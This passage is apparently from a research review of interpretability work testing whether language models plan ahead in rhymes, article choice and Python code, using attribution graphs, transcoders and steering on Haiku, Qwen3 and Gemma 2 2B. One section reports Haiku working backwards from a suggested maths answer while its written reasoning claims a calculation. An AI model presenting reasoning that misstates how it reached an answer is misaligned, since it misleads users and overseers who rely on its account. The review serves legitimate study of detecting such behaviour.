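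This makes it less likely that the researchers read planning into the graph because they hoped to see it, but it isn't the same as a blind test. Both accounts appeared after the result was known, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that they did not formally register their predictions. Although the graph contradicted the answer they expected, they were already asking whether the model planned. They had chosen rhyming verse, where planning was an obvious possibility, and had decided to trace back from the rhyme.

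The attribution graph also showed the researchers details they hadn't asked about, such as the newline, the second candidate and the link to "like". Probes like Ma and Rui's might have found "rabbit" at the newline but would probably have missed "habit". Lindsey and colleagues argue more generally that linear probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but that thinking of the right hypothesis is often harder. They report that when a graph works, its main mechanisms can become clear within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two.

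The researchers also studied a case of planning outside poetry. They gave Haiku a maths problem it could not easily solve, along with a suggested answer. The graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it, although its written reasoning presented the value as the result of a calculation. A probe for the correct intermediate value would not have detected this backward reasoning.

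### An accountant and the word "an"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen applied the method to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen had also led *Circuit Tracing*, so the two studies share many assumptions.

The simplest task needs a plan only two words long. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the next word will be "accountant". The dataset has 458 such prompts, and 105 call for "an". The 14-billion-parameter model got over 80% of these 105 right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

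Lack of knowledge alone does not explain the smaller models' failures. In a similar task about animals leaving a group, they computed that one dog remained but did not use that result in time to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the model has written "an" or "accountant". These features feed others that promote "an". To test this across the dataset, Hanna and Ameisen automatically identified planning features as those that were active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word directly or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most.

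They then set these features to zero in prompts that a model had answered correctly. The probability of the correct article fell where the answer was "an" but hardly changed where it was "a". Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. The models seem to write "a" by default and to depend on the planned word only when it requires the rarer "an".

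Hanna and Ameisen tested whether boosting the direction for "accountant" also boosts "an" simply because the two directions are similar, without any reasoning from noun to article. They boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect largely disappeared, so most of it must pass through intermediate features such as the ones for "say *an*".

It is also possible that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression, in which case choosing the article involves no planning. Hanna and Ameisen answer that models also choose "is" in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be a stock phrase. This is a fair reply, but in both tasks the model plans only one word past the next. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles *el* and *la*, produced few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models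 learn to plan task by task rather than through one general mechanism.

### A rhyme fetched late

Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen had the five models complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the largest model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time. They built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model.

In one couplet, the first line is "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and the 14-billion-parameter model continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model appears to start the second line with little information about how it will end. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of verse become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring the "-ayed" sound forward, where it promotes "laid".

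Hanna and Ameisen tested several parts of this account. When they boosted the near-end-of-line features early in the second line, all but the smallest models produced a rhyme more than two words too early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they strongly suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had originally rhymed. They also redirected the attention of the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line depended most on these features. This reduced rhyming too, but by less.

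This agrees with the patching results for Qwen3-32B, in which changing the last word of the first line changed the rhyme and changing the newline did not. The methods have different weaknesses, since the graphs need a dictionary and patching requires guessing a position beforehand. Their agreement therefore makes it fairly likely that Qwen3 models of these sizes seldom store a rhyme at the newline the way Haiku does.

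To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. This is a reasonably large effect, since these models often failed to rhyme even without the intervention. The result shows that the stored sound controls the rhyme, but not that the model has already chosen a word.

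Backward planning also requires the words before the rhyme to prepare for it. The researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then asked the model to finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the steered line had done nothing measurable to set it up, even though steering had changed those words in the larger models by more than random sampling would.

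Maar and colleagues did find backward planning, perhaps partly because they removed the first line before asking for the missing word. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so a model could still get the rhyme from it, and this could make it hard to detect if the wording also helped a little.

Some couplets did show planning over a few words. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued sentences from children's stories. With this boost, one story about a girl who saw a cat continued "in the night", where "in the" leads up to "night". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and had wording adapted to that word.

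### Why attention went where it did

The Qwen3 couplet circuit depends on the model attending to an earlier token at the right moment, and the graph can't show why it does so. In the worked example, the head placed half of its attention on "it", and the calculation held that weight fixed. If the "-it" feature had helped to attract that attention, the graph would omit that influence. Hanna and Ameisen had to establish the role of attention with separate experiments.

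In a simple example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that this output came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word rather than another. The researchers say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. Before the model converts them into shares of attention, a head's scores come from multiplying together the activations at two positions: the one that is looking and the one it might look at. If both activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

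$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d'_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the strength and direction of a feature at the first position, $z'_j$ and $d'_j$ are those of a feature at the second, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 pairs, so researchers look at the pairs with the largest contributions.

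In the Aunt Sally prompt, the attention heads that mattered matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues stopped those heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead.

They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, expecting it to work out the banana's colour and compare this with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence of that. Instead, certain heads respond when two things fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow", and others respond when they clash, such as "banana" and "red". The same heads helped to check sums. A probe for the computed answer could easily have failed, even though the model was checking the statement. A network could evaluate a candidate plan in the same way, without storing a score that a probe might find.

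This method still explains only the score for each position, and positions compete for attention, so a researcher has to inspect the scores for both "carrot" and "it" to learn why a head attended to "it" rather than "carrot". The method also replaces transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so influence through the MLPs is no longer linear. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse. It can then trace which features made a few heads carry information about "large" to the position where the model needed its opposite. The explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not work exactly like the original. Many researchers still leave attention unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, holds attention fixed and leaves explaining it to future work.

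### What the replacement model leaves out

The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error terms add the missing activity back to the graph, but nobody can interpret them, and they have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

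Even an accurate transcoder may compute its outputs differently from the original model. When the researchers disturbed both the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. Cross-layer features may also hide repeated steps, which matters for search. In the prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version merged these steps into features at the first layer. If a model refined a plan from layer to layer, as the Sokoban network does from tick to tick, this merging could hide the refinement.

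Using the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did much worse than transcoders, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got better results by improving how they calculated each neuron's influence. They also measured neurons inside the MLP, whereas earlier comparisons with learned features had used its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. They also reproduced the circuit that goes from a city to its state to the capital, with no dictionary or reconstruction error, though they still held attention fixed.

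*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps explain why neurons can work. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, many features each closely matched a single neuron, and in late layers these features often accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The remaining features varied more between training runs, which is a reason for caution about any single "rabbit" feature that researchers haven't tested by intervention.

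Individual neurons may not be specific enough to identify a planned word. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while in ordinary models the best neuron almost never did. If few neurons stand for one specific word, a neuron graph might show a planned rhyme sound but not whether the planned word is "rabbit" or "habit".

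### Success cases and labels made by hand

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They present these examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are. This is enough to support the claim that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not to show that a model has no hidden plan. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem should reduce suspicion only modestly. Kamath and colleagues have since explained some prompts that the original graphs could not, but these few cases are not enough to estimate a new success rate.

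Even in the successful cases, much depends on how people label and group the features. Transcoders often split one idea into many narrow features, so someone has to decide which ones belong together. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active in all twelve. Labels can also be wrong. While studying addition, the researchers first thought a feature represented results that end in 5, because of the text that followed its activations, but it represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

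Interventions catch some of these mistakes, but researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, which can hide a wrongly labelled one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the work of grouping features. Hanna and Ameisen use a rule to identify planning features, so they do not have to judge each case themselves, but the rule only works if the researcher already knows the planned word. That makes this stage of their study a targeted test, even though the features came from a dictionary that was not built to look for the word "accountant".

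### Choosing where to start tracing

Every graph starts from something the researcher wants to explain, usually the next token. This suits "rabbit" because the plan ends in that word. But a plan to mislead a user over several paragraphs might have no single word to trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the model's activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request.

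Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace a graph from the direction of a linear probe, so that it explains the probe's score instead of a token. In their example, a report quotes an abusive message and continues with a harmless word such as "removed". A graph traced from a toxicity probe explains how the model came to represent the message as abusive, while an ordinary graph explains why the model produced "removed".

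The two kinds of graph contained different features. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the token every time but left the probe's score almost the same. The separation was less complete for a probe that detects true statements, because removing that probe's features also changed the next token in 25% of cases.

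Researchers could also trace back from the rhyme probe in Llama-3.1-70B. If the graph led through features for "night" and "light", the model might be storing candidates at the newline. The next step would then be to change those features. Palit and colleagues tested probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, but not for planning.

Starting from a probe also brings back the original difficulty, because someone has to choose what the probe detects. The graph can then reveal unexpected causes of the chosen variable, but it doesn't help if the plan involves a different one. Checking the next token would also be a poor way to decide whether a plan matters, because a plan to end a line with "night" could determine the last word without changing the next one.

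## Gemma 2 2B: conflicting verdicts on the same model

Two studies have used learned features to look for planned rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers and about two billion parameters, and appear to contradict each other. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Jatin Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvises the end of a couplet. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reports that it commits to a rhyme at a particular token. Nainani's team tested their couplet on the instruction-tuned version, while Jacopin used the base model. But most of the conflict arises because they define a plan differently.

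### Two conditions for a planned word

Nainani and colleagues describe the model's activity with sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of its MLPs. A feature has to meet two conditions to count as planning a later word. The first, future-token encoding, requires the later word to rank near the top when the feature's direction is multiplied by the matrix that produces the model's word scores. To test the second, precursor influence, the researchers steer against the feature's direction at an earlier position and let the model continue from there. The next token and at least one token between it and the planned word have to change, and the planned word has to disappear from the output.

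They call it improvisation when a feature promotes a later word but affects the output only at the step just before that word. They give no verdict when the word already appears in the prompt or when steering turns the output into nonsense.

Taken literally, these conditions exclude even "an accountant", which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts as planning. If the next token is "an" and the planned word comes right after it, there is no token in between that could change, although the paper says its criteria work at any distance.

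Testing every feature at every layer and position would take far too long. Nainani and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt would need about 4.2 million tests, but the figures they give (26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens) multiply to about 42 million. To reduce this number, they find a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token when all the others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position. They then keep only the features that promote some later token in the model's answer, and group those that promote the same token from the same layer and position, with about 50 features per group on average. They steer each group as a whole and examine its members only if the group passes.

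Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any token before the rhyme. The features behind "habit" included one group that responded to sounds and another that responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Features that promote "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the model combines sound and meaning cues late in the line. Anthropic's team had expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to rhyme this way before they found its "rabbit" features.

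This is fairly good evidence that the model did not plan the word "habit", but weaker evidence that it had stored nothing about the rhyme. A feature for the sound "-abbit" could fail the first condition because "habit" is not near the top of its list. A dictionary of MLP outputs could also miss a sound that attention had copied from one token to another. Both possibilities are realistic. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature in the residual stream that responds to words rhyming with "night". It also responds at the newline after the first line of a couplet, where the next line must rhyme, but not at the one after the second.

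### A comma that depends on a later "1"

The same model did seem to plan on some coding problems. Nainani and colleagues ran their procedure on 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model solves. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached neither verdict on the other 36.

In one problem, the model has to write a function that sorts pairs of school subjects and marks by the mark. Without intervention, it follows `return sorted(marks` with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second item of each pair, the mark. Features at the word "sorted" already promote the "1" when the model is about to write the comma, eight tokens earlier. When the researchers subtracted the directions of those features with a strength of 80, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1". Without the extra argument,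 Python sorts the pairs alphabetically by subject, so the function fails its tests.

The result meets all three requirements of precursor influence, but the requirements are not independent here. The "1" occurs only inside the argument that the comma introduces, so anything that made the model close the bracket early would have removed it. Steering the model strongly in an unrelated direction might also have made it close the bracket early, and the paper reports no such comparison. The earliest of these features is in the model's first layer, so it may reflect little more than a common association between sorting and `x[1]` in Python code. A more convincing test would be to replace the features for "1" with features for "0" and check whether the model still writes the comma but ends with `x[0]`.

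The main text and appendix disagree about a second example, in which the task is to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. According to the main text, the model opens a bracket because it is planning the "2", and suppressing that plan makes it write `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` instead. But the appendix lists the suppressed token as "1", which already appears in the prompt and is still there in the altered output. If the appendix is right, the example fails the study's conditions.

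The base model's attempt at this problem comes closer to search. The model promoted both the "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and when the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the right formula. The two candidates apparently competed, though the experiment doesn't show how the model evaluated them. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of 13 planning problems. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning helps the model choose between plans it could already form, but the planning problems may also be harder.

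### A peak at the last token

The base model that Jacopin studied never rhymed after a single line of verse, but it rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt began with a complete couplet. In the main example, the first two lines end in "night" and "light". The third line is "She wandered in the dark about," and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage", where the model normally adds a word such as "out".

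Jacopin used a cross-layer transcoder with about 426,000 features and picked out those whose directions closely matched the vector for a particular English word. He then suppressed the features for words ending in "-out" and injected the feature for "around" at one token position at a time. The probability that the model would write "around" next stayed near $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for injections at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457.

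Jacopin repeated this with 136 pairings of a prompt and an injected word. In 95 of them (70%), the probability of the injected word was highest at the last token. But the probability reached 0.1 in only nine of the 136 pairings, and in 98 it never rose above one in a million.

The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the planning site in Haiku. Jacopin corrected this in July 2026. Haiku's site is the newline before the second line, but in further experiments, including one in which the model composed a full line, intervening there had no effect in Gemma 2 2B or in Llama 3.2 1B, the other model in the study. Jacopin now calls the last token a "commitment site" and claims to have replicated only the finding that the effect is confined to one position. The claim that transcoders are necessary now covers only a comparison with six other methods, and a claim about how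 many layers a model needs to commit to a rhyme is now presented as a hypothesis.

### A plan or the next word

The prompt about the hidden passage ends just before the rhyming word. Steering there can change the rhyme, but no words remain for a planned rhyme to influence. An effect that appears only at this step is improvisation under the definitions in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The prompts for Llama also end just before the rhyme. One has three lines rhyming with "shore" and stops at "And opened up the", before a word such as "door".

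The method would also tend to produce a peak at the last token whether or not the model had a plan. After the last layer, the activation at that position determines the next word. If $d$ is the feature's direction and $u$ is the vector that the model uses to score "around", adding $d$ there with strength $\alpha$ raises the word's score by roughly

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\alpha\,(d \cdot u)}{r}$$

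where $r$ is the factor by which the model rescales the stream. Jacopin had chosen features whose direction $d$ resembled the word's own vector, and Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read words and to score them, so $d \cdot u$ is large. Raising the probability from $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to 0.457 takes an increase of about 16.6 in the log odds. A strong enough push can supply that even if the model had never considered "around".

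A vector injected at an earlier position can reach the last position only if attention in a later layer carries it there. The "around" feature is in layer 22 and the model's last layer is 25, so three later layers can do this. No layers follow layer 25, so a feature there can affect the next word only from the last position. Many of the rhyme features are in layer 25, including the one for "black", which gave the best result with a larger transcoder. For those features, the experiment could not have found an earlier planning site even if the model had one.

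So the sweep shows that these features can control the next word, but it says little about when the model normally chooses its rhyme.

### Six methods that failed

Before finding features that worked, Jacopin tried six other ways of redirecting the rhyme, and none made the target word the model's top prediction. To check that the methods could work at all, Jacopin applied one to a fact. Adding the difference between the activations for France and Germany changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%. With the same procedure, the probability stayed below 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups. Jacopin concluded that the model stores facts as directions in the residual stream but has no such direction for a planned rhyme. The body of the corrected paper still says that planning "requires sparse feature decomposition to observe".

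That conclusion can't be right as it stands, because injecting a transcoder feature is also a form of steering: it adds vectors to the residual stream. Since that experiment succeeded, suitable vectors exist, and the first six methods didn't find them.

The paper's appendix helps explain why. Four of the six methods injected features from the same transcoder and differed mainly in how they chose the features. Jacopin scored all six only on whether the target word ranked first, whereas the later experiment measured the word's probability. A method could therefore have raised that probability from almost zero to 0.4 and still counted as a failure. According to the appendix, the six methods also introduced a new rhyme without suppressing the old one. This explains less, since one method used the difference between two rhyme groups, which should subtract the old rhyme as it adds the new one,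 and another replaced the whole activation.

The replacement experiment looks like the strongest evidence of the six, but it is hard to interpret. Jacopin replaced the activation at the last position with one from a second prompt that should naturally produce the target rhyme, but the target never became the top prediction. If the replacement had been made after the last layer, the model would have reproduced its prediction for the second prompt exactly. So either Jacopin patched an earlier layer, after which the model could still retrieve the old rhyme from "about", or the target was not the model's top prediction for the second prompts.

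A simple difference of averages did redirect rhymes in the models that Maar and colleagues tested, but they added it at the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right sound. Jacopin intervened at the last token and looked for one target word, which is a harder goal even in larger models. The strength of the intervention may also matter. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues multiplied the difference of averages by 1.5, directions from a sparse autoencoder by 100, and the weights of a probe by 400. Jacopin's range of 0 to 16 could therefore be ample or far too small, depending on the length of the vectors. Gemma 2 9B produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts when Maar and colleagues added the autoencoder directions at the newline.

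Gemma 2 2B might still be different. The plan for Maar and colleagues' project on Manifund, a website for funding research, lists Gemma 2 9B and 27B but not 2B. But the six failures are weak evidence that the small model lacks a direction for rhyme. Replacing Paris with Berlin was a positive control for facts, but there was none for rhymes. Running the same methods on Gemma 2 9B would have provided one.

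### Facts and definitions

| | Nainani and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | A particular later word | A particular word from another rhyme group |
| Format | Autoencoder features of MLP outputs that promote the word | Transcoder features whose direction resembles the word's vector |
| Location | Any layer and position that helps predict the next token | Each prompt position in turn, often in late layers |
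| Criterion | Suppression changes the next token and a later one, and removes the planned word | Suppressing one rhyme and injecting another raises the new word's probability most at one position |
| Verdict on rhyme | Improvisation | Commitment at the last prompt token |

The two studies have similar findings despite their different verdicts. In both, features for a rhyme word have their effect just before the model writes it. Neither found an earlier representation that shapes the line, and since the correction, neither claims that the newline matters. Jacopin calls the late choice a commitment and Nainani's team calls it improvisation, so they disagree about definitions. Neither study's evidence meets the standard for a planned rhyme in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

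The two papers disagree about whether the residual stream has a usable direction for rhyme. Nainani's team steered the model by subtracting feature directions from that stream, and the directions for "habit" mattered at the last step. This result is some evidence against Jacopin's claim, although the two experiments used different versions of the model and different prompts.

Their results on code also look contradictory. Jacopin searched a transcoder with 2.5 million features for ones specific to programming and found none. For example, the features for "long" represented the English adjective, and those for "for" represented the preposition. Jacopin concluded that the method could not be applied to code, but allowed that the model might plan code in some other way. Nainani and colleagues had reported planning in code for tokens such as "1" and "sort". These tokens are not specific to programming,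 so a search for features that belong only to code would miss their features even if the model used them to plan a program.

### An experiment that could decide

To decide between the two accounts of rhyme, researchers would need to stop the prompt at the end of a line and let the model write the whole next line. They could use both versions of Gemma 2 2B and start each prompt with a finished couplet, so that the base model rhymes reliably. They would then change the activations separately at the last word of the line, at the newline and at each later token. Replacing the whole activation, one layer at a time, as Ma and Rui did, would avoid having to guess how the model encodes a plan. Researchers should count any word with the new rhyme sound as a success and record whether the words before it changed too.

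If a change several words before the end of the line altered both the rhyme and the words that prepare for it, the model would be planning, and the verdict of improvisation would be wrong for those couplets. If only changes at the final step had an effect, what Jacopin calls commitment would be improvisation. An effect at the last word of the previous line would not show when the model chose the rhyme. To find that out, researchers could let the model write half the line and then block its attention to everything before that line. If it still rhymed, it must have stored the rhyme or begun preparing for it by then. To distinguish between these, they could give the model only the half-written line and see whether the wording was enough to produce the rhyme.

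Researchers could use the same prompts to settle the disagreement about directions. They would add a difference of averages and Jacopin's transcoder features at the same positions, try a wide range of strengths for each, and score them in the same way. Repeating the tests on Gemma 2 9B would show whether the procedure can detect a rhyme stored at the newline. Jacopin's later experiments make it unlikely that the 2B model stores a plan at the newline, but they leave open whether it selects a rhyme partway through the line.
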